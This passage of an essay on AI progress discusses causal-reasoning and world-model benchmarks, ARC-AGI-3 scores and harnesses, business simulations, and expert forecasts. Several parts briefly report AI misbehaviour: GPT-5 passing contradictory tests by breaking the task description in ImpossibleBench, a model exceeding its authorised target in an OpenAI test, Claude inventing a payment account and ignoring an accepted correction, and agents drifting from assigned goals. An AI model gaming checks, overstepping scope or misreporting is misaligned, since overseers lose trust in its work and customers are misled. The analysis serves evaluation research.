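On the "all" rule, GPT-5 did better than the adults as a group, 92% against 67%, and its successful runs took about as many tests as theirs (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues write that the models lag behind the best human explorers on this rule, but they define the best explorers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. Adults who only watched someone else's tests picked the right objects 45% of the time under the "all" rule, against 69% for those who did the testing, which supports the idea that acting helps.

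In another puzzle, OpenLock, the player opens a door by pushing levers in the right order. Three sequences open the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 80 people who had played it for a 2018 study. People succeeded 65% of the time and needed 20.7 attempts on average. Gemini 3 Flash, playing through text, always succeeded and needed 9.1. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also needed fewer attempts than people.

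The models did less well at applying a causal structure from one puzzle to another. People who had already solved a puzzle with the same structure needed 33% fewer attempts on the next one, and they benefited from the start of their search for the first solution. Gemini 3 Flash needed 19% fewer attempts, GPT-5.2 needed 10% more, and no model benefited until it had found one solution in the new puzzle. Xiang and colleagues see this as a fundamental limitation.

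That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The models read a description of the earlier solutions, whereas people had found those solutions themselves. Gemini also had less room to improve, and after transfer it still needed only 7.3 attempts, about half the 13.9 that people needed. Models do seem to depend more on how the problem is presented. When GPT-5.2 got images instead of text, its success rate fell from 100% to 39% on one of the two structures and from 67% to 10% on the other.

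### Finding hidden causes on a budget

Harder tests appeared during 2026, mostly without human players. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies records of imaginary crystals, changes one property of a test crystal at a time, and predicts the frequency of another crystal. It also has to write down the causal graph it infers. With six variables and only the records to work from, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs scored only 0.47 out of 1. When it could also experiment, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its graph score rose to 0.80. Scoring only the predictions would have missed how little of the mechanism the model had found from the records alone.

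Failed runs used only about half of their experiment budget and ended with theories that contradicted the agent's own data, so running out of experiments was not the main problem. Having the agent check its theory against that data before answering raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on four variables from 48% to 60%.

Scores on causal reasoning benchmarks need careful interpretation. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) found that a classical algorithm recovered causal graphs better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% that random graphs scored. They present this as a check of their benchmark, not a verdict on the models.

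*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to a real investigation. The output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why. There are about 25 controls. Some act on the cause, while others relieve a symptom, do harm or do nothing. The program assigns these roles at random, so the agent can't rely on general knowledge of greenhouses. One control misleadingly improves the reported figure without improving the real one. To pass, the agent must recommend a fix that recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the mechanism.

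GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of 54 simulated systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Because Chen and colleagues recorded every experiment, they could see how far each investigation got. These are the percentages of systems in each model's first run:

| Model | Tested a control that matters on its own | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
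| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on a companion test in which models are told what to compare. Answering a given causal question is evidently easier than working out what to ask. The GPT-6 models nearly always tested a control that mattered, but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix also required. When two independent causes had lowered the output, or when the treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, no model found a working fix in more than 6% of cases.

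Sceptics can point to a short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tested them in turn. It found a working fix in about 51% of systems, against 53% for GPT-6 Astra. But the script kept all its data, whereas the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to look at earlier data. When Astra could see the full history, its pass rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run. Some of the apparent weakness in causal reasoning is therefore due to poor note-taking.

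GPT-6 Astra did much better on *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), where the agent has to find every direct cause of an outcome. Suppose each unit of X raises M by 2, and each unit of M raises the outcome by 3. Raising X by 1 then raises the outcome by 6, although X has no direct effect. To find out that the effect is indirect, the agent has to change X while holding M fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment. Variables have random strings for names, and each observation or experiment uses up part of a budget.

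Most models did not run controlled experiments unless told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none in 15 tasks, even when it could see the causal graph. But when given data from controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks, compared with 9 when given the same amount of uncontrolled data. Three other models ran controlled experiments after being given a written five-step procedure, and they scored 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra ran them without help and scored 100%.

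Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of all errors to poor or missing experiments and the rest to misreading good evidence. That figure is probably too high. Their method ignores what an agent learns by analysing observations, which is a valid way to find direct causes here because no cause is hidden. Several of their studies also used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the frontier.

People would presumably make mistakes in these games too, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report human scores. Liu and colleagues used a scripted statistician, a program that tests each candidate with a controlled experiment, and it was exactly right in 299 of 300 trials. So the best model now matches a textbook procedure when all the variables are visible and effects add up. It still fails about half the time on problems with hidden causes, doses that work only within a range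 and combined treatments.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which copes with enough changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. Each change is an intervention on one or more variables, or a random mixture of interventions, and the agent knows which change has happened when it chooses what to do.

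A simplified example shows how an agent's choices reveal its causal model. The agent bets on rain or no rain and wins a fixed prize if it is right. We want to know p, the probability it assigns to rain if someone forces the humidity up. We tell it that with probability q someone will keep the weather dry, and otherwise someone will raise the humidity. The chance of rain is now (1 − q)p, so an agent that bets well chooses rain as long as this exceeds one half. If it switches to "no rain" at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. That is P(rain | do(high humidity)), a probability at Pearl's second level. Enough such bets reveal the whole causal graph behind the payoff, along with its probabilities.

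If the agent is only nearly optimal, the model we recover is only approximately right, and it may lack some weak causal links. The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decisions don't affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as a bet doesn't change the weather.
- The best decision depends on the circumstances. If one action were always best, an agent could be perfectly robust and know nothing.
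- The agent does well under every change in a very large family. Coping with most of them is not enough.

The assumption about decisions excludes most of what agents do, since actions usually change the environment. Richens, Everitt and colleagues dropped it in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent can reach a wide range of goals that take many steps, an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each result. These probabilities form a model of the agent's surroundings, which must be more accurate the longer the goals are and the more reliably the agent reaches them. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with incomplete information and randomness.

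Sceptics can use these theorems to argue that models without a causal model will fail under some change, so testers should look for that change. Optimists can use them to argue that causal understanding is not a separate ingredient, because training that makes agents reliable in enough situations has to produce it. The theorems don't establish whether any current training method makes agents that reliable, or how much data it would need to do so. They also concern what an observer could work out from behaviour, so the network need not contain anything that looks like a causal graph.

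### Taxis and planets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for such models inside networks that predict well. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each network predicted the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The networks found short routes very well, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs looked little like Manhattan.

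They then added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn, either a random one or the one the network ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. All the networks did well without detours and worse as detours became more common. A network trained on random walks through the city did better with detours than those trained on near-shortest routes. That fits the optimists' reply, since random walks show what happens after turns that a sensible driver would never make.

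*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-analyses the taxi networks and disputes part of the conclusion. A garbled map could mean that the network has learned the wrong streets, or that it has the right streets but loses track of where it is or how to use them. The re-analysis traces the failures and concludes that a network can have an accurate map and still navigate unreliably. The routes are wrong in either case, so the detour test is more useful than the map for predicting what an AI can do. Separate tests are needed to measure how well current agents pursue a goal when their picture of the world is wrong.

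The planetary test is harder for optimists to explain away. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples to learn that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but the forces this network predicted implied a nonsensical law.

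Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has found the mechanism. Kepler described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. This network had seen only orbits, and nothing in its training rewarded it for representing forces. The result supports the claim that learning from passive observation can miss causes, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has read physics textbooks and can run its own simulations.

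### Three forecasts

A forecast that some model will beat the average adult at a simple causal puzzle would be useless, because GPT-5 already has. The forecasts below concern tasks where current models fail or where nobody has published a result. The probabilities are guesses at the estimates of a sceptic, who thinks that models imitate causal reasoning, and an optimist, who thinks that they are learning to do it.

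| Forecast | Sceptic | Optimist | Likelihood ratio if yes | Likelihood ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2027, a model on public sale finds a working fix in at least half of 120 new ACED systems that have two independent causes or a hidden subgroup. It has 15 experiments and sees its full history. | 15% | 60% | 4.0 for the optimist | 2.1 for the sceptic |
| By 31 December 2027, a model on public sale names exactly the right causes in at least 60% of 300 new Causal Discovery Bench tasks, with a fifth of the usual budget. | 25% | 65% | 2.6 for the optimist | 2.1 for the sceptic |
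| By 31 March 2027, a model on public sale, working without tools, solves both problems in at least 95% of 200 unpublished pairs like the two kidney-stone stories. The numbers in a pair are the same and the right answers are opposite. | 60% | 95% | 1.6 for the optimist | 8.0 for the sceptic |

The ACED forecast should include a human baseline, because neither the scripts nor any model has solved these systems, and 15 experiments may be too few. If the deadline passes without a success, the question should count as a "no" only if a panel of statisticians with the same budget solves at least half of a sample of the systems. Otherwise, the question should be void.

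On a fifth of the usual budget, Liu and colleagues' scripted statistician was exactly right in 60 of 300 trials. A model would have to be exactly right three times as often by choosing which tests to skip, so following a textbook procedure would not be enough.

The paired problems are the easiest test to run, because they need no new model or simulator, only an author who keeps them off the internet. They also block the shortcut that Clarke and colleagues found in CLadder. A rule that uses only the numbers gives the same answer to both problems in a pair, so it gets one wrong and never solves a complete pair. Someone who gives the optimist's view a 30% chance should move to about 40% if a model passes and to about 5% if none does.

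## Testing whether models reach goals when their picture of the world is wrong

An agent can understand causes well and still be wrong about its surroundings, for example because a supplier has moved or the manual describes last year's software. In the causal puzzles, players were told that something was hidden and given a budget for finding it. In ordinary work nobody warns the agent, so it starts on a plan based on a false belief and has to discover the mistake from how the plan fails. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't cover this step, because it assumes the agent knows which change has happened.

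### Defining and measuring recovery

An agent is robust to an error in its world model if it starts with the error and still reaches its original goal by noticing that something doesn't fit, revising the model and making a new plan.

A courier agent might have to bring a parcel across a river by noon, using a map that shows a bridge on the direct route. In 30 of 100 runs that bridge is closed, but a second bridge upstream leaves enough time for a detour. One agent sees the barrier, marks the bridge as closed and drives upstream, so it delivers the parcel in all 100 runs. Another keeps driving up to the barrier until noon, so it delivers the parcel in only 70. If the map were right every time, both agents would deliver the parcel in all 100 runs, so a test with accurate maps wouldn't show the difference between them.

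Other behaviour can pass for recovery in such a test. An agent with live traffic data never plans to use the closed bridge, so its success doesn't show how it handles bad information. The agent that keeps retrying would succeed if the bridge reopened after ten minutes, so the closure has to last. An agent might also leave the parcel at a shop on the near bank and report a delivery. It replanned, but for a different goal, so the judge has to check where the parcel is. The original goal must also stay achievable, because if both bridges were closed, the right response would be to tell the customer.

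A simple measure, R, divides success with a planted error by success without it:

R = s₁ / s₀

Here s₁ is the success rate in runs with the error, and s₀ is the rate in runs without it. The courier that replans has R = (30/30) / (70/70) = 1, and the one that doesn't replan has R = (0/30) / (70/70) = 0.

An ordinary benchmark score hides this difference. If a fraction e of the runs contain an error, the overall success rate S is:

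S = (1 − e) × s₀ + e × s₁ = s₀ × [1 − e × (1 − R)]

With e = 30%, the stubborn courier scores 70%. With e = 5%, it scores 95%, and most people would call it reliable. Benchmarks usually supply correct instructions and working tools, which puts e near zero, so we can learn almost nothing about R from S.

Testers should also keep the world the same and change only what the agent has been led to believe. A closed bridge makes the trip longer, so an agent might fail more often even if its map showed the closure. Suppose it succeeds in 100% of runs with the bridge open, 80% with the bridge closed and a correct map, and 60% with the bridge closed and a wrong map. Dividing 60 by 80 gives R = 0.75, which isolates the effect of the false belief. Dividing 60 by 100 would also include the effect of the longer trip.

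An agent that succeeds 10% of the time with or without the error has a perfect R of 1 even though it usually fails, so a report should give both success rates. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. If an agent recovers in 24 of 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true recovery rate runs from about 63% to 90%. A barrier across the road is much easier to notice than a tool that returns a wrong number without warning, so a test that plants only obvious errors will overstate how well the agent recovers.

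### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, is the most closely watched test of something like this ability. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, 25 of them public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test companies' models and keeps the last 55 for its own competition.

At each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells it what the cells depict, what the controls do or how to win. It then presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or chooses undo. The grid changes only in response to an action, so the agent can think for as long as it likes. When it completes a level, it moves on to the next. The first level is easy and introduces the basic rule, and later levels add rules and combine them. In one game, called cd82, the player copies a small target picture by turning a bucket to face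 the right way and dipping it in paint. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid resembling existing games.

A player almost always begins with a wrong theory of the game. Acting on it uses moves, and the number of moves determines the score. Restarting a level also uses a move, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

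ARC Prize has ten members of the public try each candidate game without instructions, and a game can qualify only if at least two of them finish every level. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they took and uses the upper median as the standard, such as the third best of five. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

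The score has three steps:

- Level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², with a cap that gives a very quick agent only slightly more than full marks. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores 0.
- Game score = the average of the level scores, where level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished.
- Final score = the average over all games.

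Suppose an agent playing a five-level game matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on level 3 and never finishes level 4. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%. An agent that finished all five levels with twice as many actions as people would also get 25%. A low score can mean either that the agent never recovers from its wrong theories or that it recovers slowly. A level that takes five times the human number of actions scores only 0.04, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point to save money.

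The score isn't the same as R, because there is no run in which the agent knows the rules from the start. A model could fail because it never finds the rules or because it knows them and plans badly. *DiG-bench* (2026) runs its discovery games once with the rules supplied and once without them, which provides the missing comparison. It also describes a side experiment, outside the benchmark, that used text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games to see how much of the difficulty comes from reading the picture.

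### How models failed in the spring

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models usually saw correctly what a single action did, but either failed to build a theory of the game from it or built the wrong theory and kept it.

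Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough for the plan to work anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus concluded that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. In the bucket game, it had worked out by its sixth step that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target.

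GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on anything. Both models kept mistaking new games for famous ones. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout and spent its moves testing Breakout's rules.

These are clear failures of recovery, but coding agents did the first reading and a person then checked their findings. The games also ran under conditions that OpenAI soon showed were unusually hard on the models' memory.

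### Scores from July onwards

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had recently finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8%. It found two causes in the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and short notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched to the settings its own products use, which keep the reasoning and summarise a conversation that grows too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

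ARC Prize has since published two scores for leading models, one with its Standard harness and one with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built. The table's scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for most of the later Standard scores, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

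| Model | Date, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

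ARC Prize doesn't list which harness produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it can't be the Standard harness if Faisal's 81.2% is right. The most widely shared comparison in September was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, but as TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, those results come from different tests. Even on the Standard harness alone, the score rose eightfold in eight weeks.

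ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, with its provider's memory features, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved the games would need far more exploration than a person. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model plays about as efficiently as people do once it works out the rules.

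A sceptic who predicted in March that no model would pass 50% by the end of the year would have been wrong on both harnesses. But companies may have trained their models on thousands of similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that this probably happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles, where Gemini 3 used the colour code without being told it. Nobody has published evidence of such training for the new games, and the 55 test games differ by design from the public ones. If it happened, it would raise scores without making a model better at recovering from mistaken beliefs in an office or a shop. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

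### Where the ability lies

People disagree about whether the higher scores reflect the model's own ability. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage on the Standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. Deciding this is part of recovering from an error, because an agent that doesn't note why it abandoned a theory may well adopt it again.

The higher number seems more useful for most purposes. A person playing one of these games remembers their previous move and why they made it. The adapter gives the model roughly the same kind of memory and contains no hints about any game. Customers also get these memory features when they use the model in its developer's products, so the higher number is closer to what an employer would see.

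One result complicates OpenAI's explanation. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. If that setting means the model does little or no private reasoning, there was hardly any reasoning to keep, and most of the gain must have come from better handling of the history. In either case, Astra had lacked memory, and it could already replace a wrong theory when it had access to its earlier observations.

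Some harnesses supply much more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes software that makes a model write down each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with everything that has happened, and revise it before planning further. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 99% on the public games, a figure ARC Prize has not verified. The researchers also used the stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can only raise the average. More importantly, the ability in question is noticing a mismatch and revising the theory, and here people wrote software that makes the model do both.

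Procedures of that kind don't always transfer. When ARC Prize tried one from Duke University on games that the procedure's designers had not seen, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. Astra seems to invent its own procedures when it can run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find paths, handle fights, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize cautions that the people in its tests had no code interpreter, or even a scratch pad.

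The open competition gives reason to be cautious about interpreting scores. Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56% on games that no competitor had seen, according to Faisal, using software that anyone can run offline. The winner of the 2025 preview, also from Tufa Labs, had reached 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the image and then tried them. That system had little that could be called a theory, and it still scored far higher than the best language models did at the launch in March, though on different games.

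Testers could help settle the argument by letting a model master three levels of a game, swapping the effects of two keys without telling it, and comparing its success on the fourth level with that of a copy that was told about the swap. Running this test on both harnesses would show how much of the recovery depends on memory. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Shops and long games

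Running a business takes longer than solving a puzzle and gives slower feedback. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The model orders stock by e-mail, sets prices and collects the cash, in runs of more than 20 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, and with $476 in its worst run. The one person who tried ended with $844.

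In that run, the model first mistakenly believed that an order had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misunderstood when the business would fail, and it decided to close down, which the simulation didn't allow. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. Every model had some runs that collapsed, often after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and when the model's memory filled up. Memory therefore probably wasn't the whole problem here, though it explains much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

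Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop's worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A tester who read only Claude's messages would have seen it accept the correction but missed that its behavior did not change.

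These failures became a standard argument against short timelines in 2025. Sceptics said that a model that can't run a vending machine as well as a teenager could is unlikely to run a research programme. The usual answer was that companies had only begun to train models on long tasks with tools in late 2024, so 2026 would be the first fair test of such training. The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit that answer, but results on business tasks fit it less well. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, although these models get nearly perfect scores on the puzzle games. The site that published Faisal's article also ran a headline in December about AI agents that ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours and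 lost money on every one. That is weak evidence, since most new businesses lose money in their first three days.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, taking 813 hours in its first run and about 406 in its second. Google DeepMind's technical report on the model describes a mistake much like the one with the closed bridge. A thirsty guard blocks a road in the game, and the player has to buy him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini had evidently learned about both versions, and it spent many hours looking for the tea. The report adds that false beliefs in the model's notes and list of goals could take a very long time to remove.

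The people running the first game also adjusted the software along the way, which partly explains that recovery. OpenAI now reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only screen images, and that it has beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The second result is better evidence because the model could not have read a guide to that game during training. OpenAI gives no success rate over repeated runs for either result.

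### Faulty tools, false tests and drifting goals

Planted errors are easiest to control when the fault is in a tool. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Jimin Sun and colleagues gave language models a broken calculator and found that the models often trusted its wrong answers, even on sums they could do on their own. The models did better when warned that the tool might be wrong. They were much weaker than today's models, but the design is close to what R requires, because the sum stays the same and only the tool changes.

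A false instruction tests whether the agent keeps the right goal. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. A program can then pass only by breaking the description, and an honest agent should report the conflict or follow the description and fail. In one version, GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the impossible tasks. It noticed that its first solution didn't work and found another that did, which looks like recovery, but the second solution broke the description. Similarly, several 2026 reports of agents acting outside their permitted scope are evidence of persistence but don't show that an agent had corrected its picture of the world. In one of these, an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

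Agents can also drift from their goals when no obstacle is in the way. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues at Apollo Research and elsewhere gave agents one goal, then had them work for a long time under pressure to pursue a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. As their records grew longer, they became more likely to continue the patterns in them. The same tendency could make a false belief harder to recover from late in a task than early on, because by then the agent's record is full of actions based on that belief.

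### Patel's tax forecast

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay on why he didn't expect AGI very soon, with a forecast that depends heavily on this ability. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The AI would have to collect receipts from different websites, find what was missing, e-mail people for invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. He compared AI's computer skills in 2025 to the writing skills of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and noted that getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years.

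People's financial records rarely match their descriptions of them. An invoice is missing, the bank lists a supplier under another name, or someone replies with last year's document. An agent that relies on the first summary it reads will file a wrong tax return without seeing an error message. OSWorld 2.0 includes a short version of this problem, an expense claim that changes while the agent is working.

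Patel's forecast covers one firm and leaves the judging to him. The version below keeps his task and adds the planted error.

| Part | What Patel wrote | A version that can be graded |
|---|---|---|
| System | AI | Any agent on public sale whose developer has not seen the test records |
| Task | His own firm's taxes, from start to finish | Federal income tax returns for 60 American firms with fewer than ten staff, starting from a mailbox and a set of logins and ending with submission to a copy of the tax authority's system |
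| Planted error | None | The agent does every return twice from a fresh start, once with an accurate summary of the firm's accounts and once with a summary that is wrong in two places that affect the tax |
| Success | As good as a competent general manager | Two accountants find no mistake that changes the tax owed by more than 1%, in at least 48 of the 60 returns with the wrong summary |
| Budget | A manager's week | Seven days and $2,000 per return |
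| Deadline | 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Void if | Nothing | Fewer than half of ten human managers succeed on a sample of the returns with the wrong summary |
| Probability | 50% | 50% |

The test uses a copy of the tax system because an agent could fail on the real one for unrelated reasons, such as a bank that blocks automated logins or a form that legally needs a person's signature. The records are the same in both runs, so R reflects only the effect of the false belief. An agent that gets 50 returns right with the accurate summary and 48 with the wrong one has R = 0.96. One that gets 58 and 30 has R = 0.52, and would do bookkeeping very well until its information went out of date.

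Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should probably give the forecast about 90%, and a sceptic who thinks models can't repair their own mistakes might give it 20%. Both figures are guesses. If they are right, a yes is 4.5 times as probable on the first view as on the sceptic's, and a no is 8 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on the first. The paired returns could also produce evidence well before the deadline, since testers can run them on every new model and see whether R rises along with the number of correct returns.

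## Testing whether models can do new work that is hard to check

Much of what researchers, managers and designers do is hard to check. An accountant can tell whether a tax return is right, but it can take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, and experts may still disagree afterwards. This matters for timelines because much recent progress came from training on problems with checkable answers, and sceptics doubt that the resulting skill carries over to this kind of work.

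### Ruthenis's forecast

Thane Ruthenis works on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems think and choose. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. His main claims were these:

- Training on checkable tasks makes models reliable tools for those tasks but doesn't carry over much to work that is hard to verify. Letting models grade each other's answers might bring a one-time gain.
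- Models solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, along with close neighbours of those problems. They appear to do more because people have a poor idea of what the data contains.
- Acting on one's own requires staying on course after a task has grown far more complex than any memorised pattern. Ruthenis thought models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been.

He expected language models to be useful and widespread tools by the 2030s, but he did not expect AGI or AI engineers that work alone by then. He thought someone would then find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. He didn't think that longer chains of reasoning would lead to "math being solved", but if they did, he could not estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might not hold.

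Parts of this forecast are hard to grade. Ruthenis allowed that the different approach might be only "a slight tweak" to the design of language models, so a company that reached AGI in 2028 with a modified language model could fit his forecast. Other sceptics set the limit differently. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes Yann LeCun as expecting AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models, and Gary Marcus as expecting a combination with other methods. Ruthenis also predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements. He meant models trained with vastly more computing than GPT-4, but a company can give those names to any model. In the comments he put his confidence in the forecast at about 80%, and several readers who shared his general picture gave it 60–70%.

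Ruthenis doesn't seem to have graded the forecast since. In September 2025 he began a series of posts on building world models separately from language models, as a way to make AGI safe. The posts are consistent with him still expecting a different approach, but they don't test whether he is right.

### FrontierMath

Ruthenis did give a date for one benchmark, FrontierMath, which he mostly expected models to beat by the end of 2025. He added that it was "not that difficult". FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Most of the problems are private, and a program can check the answers. His forecast was too optimistic, since GPT-5.4 Pro set a record in 2026 with only 50% on the three easier tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

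Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier to FrontierMath in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. That autumn GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

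The last jump partly reflects a change in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which probably lowered the earlier scores. The corrected version has 43 problems in the fourth tier, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. If the score covers only the private ones, 97.6% means 40 out of 41.

OpenAI's access to the problems is a more obvious worry. The company paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 original fourth-tier problems with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. Cheating would have produced a higher score on the 28 than on the 20.

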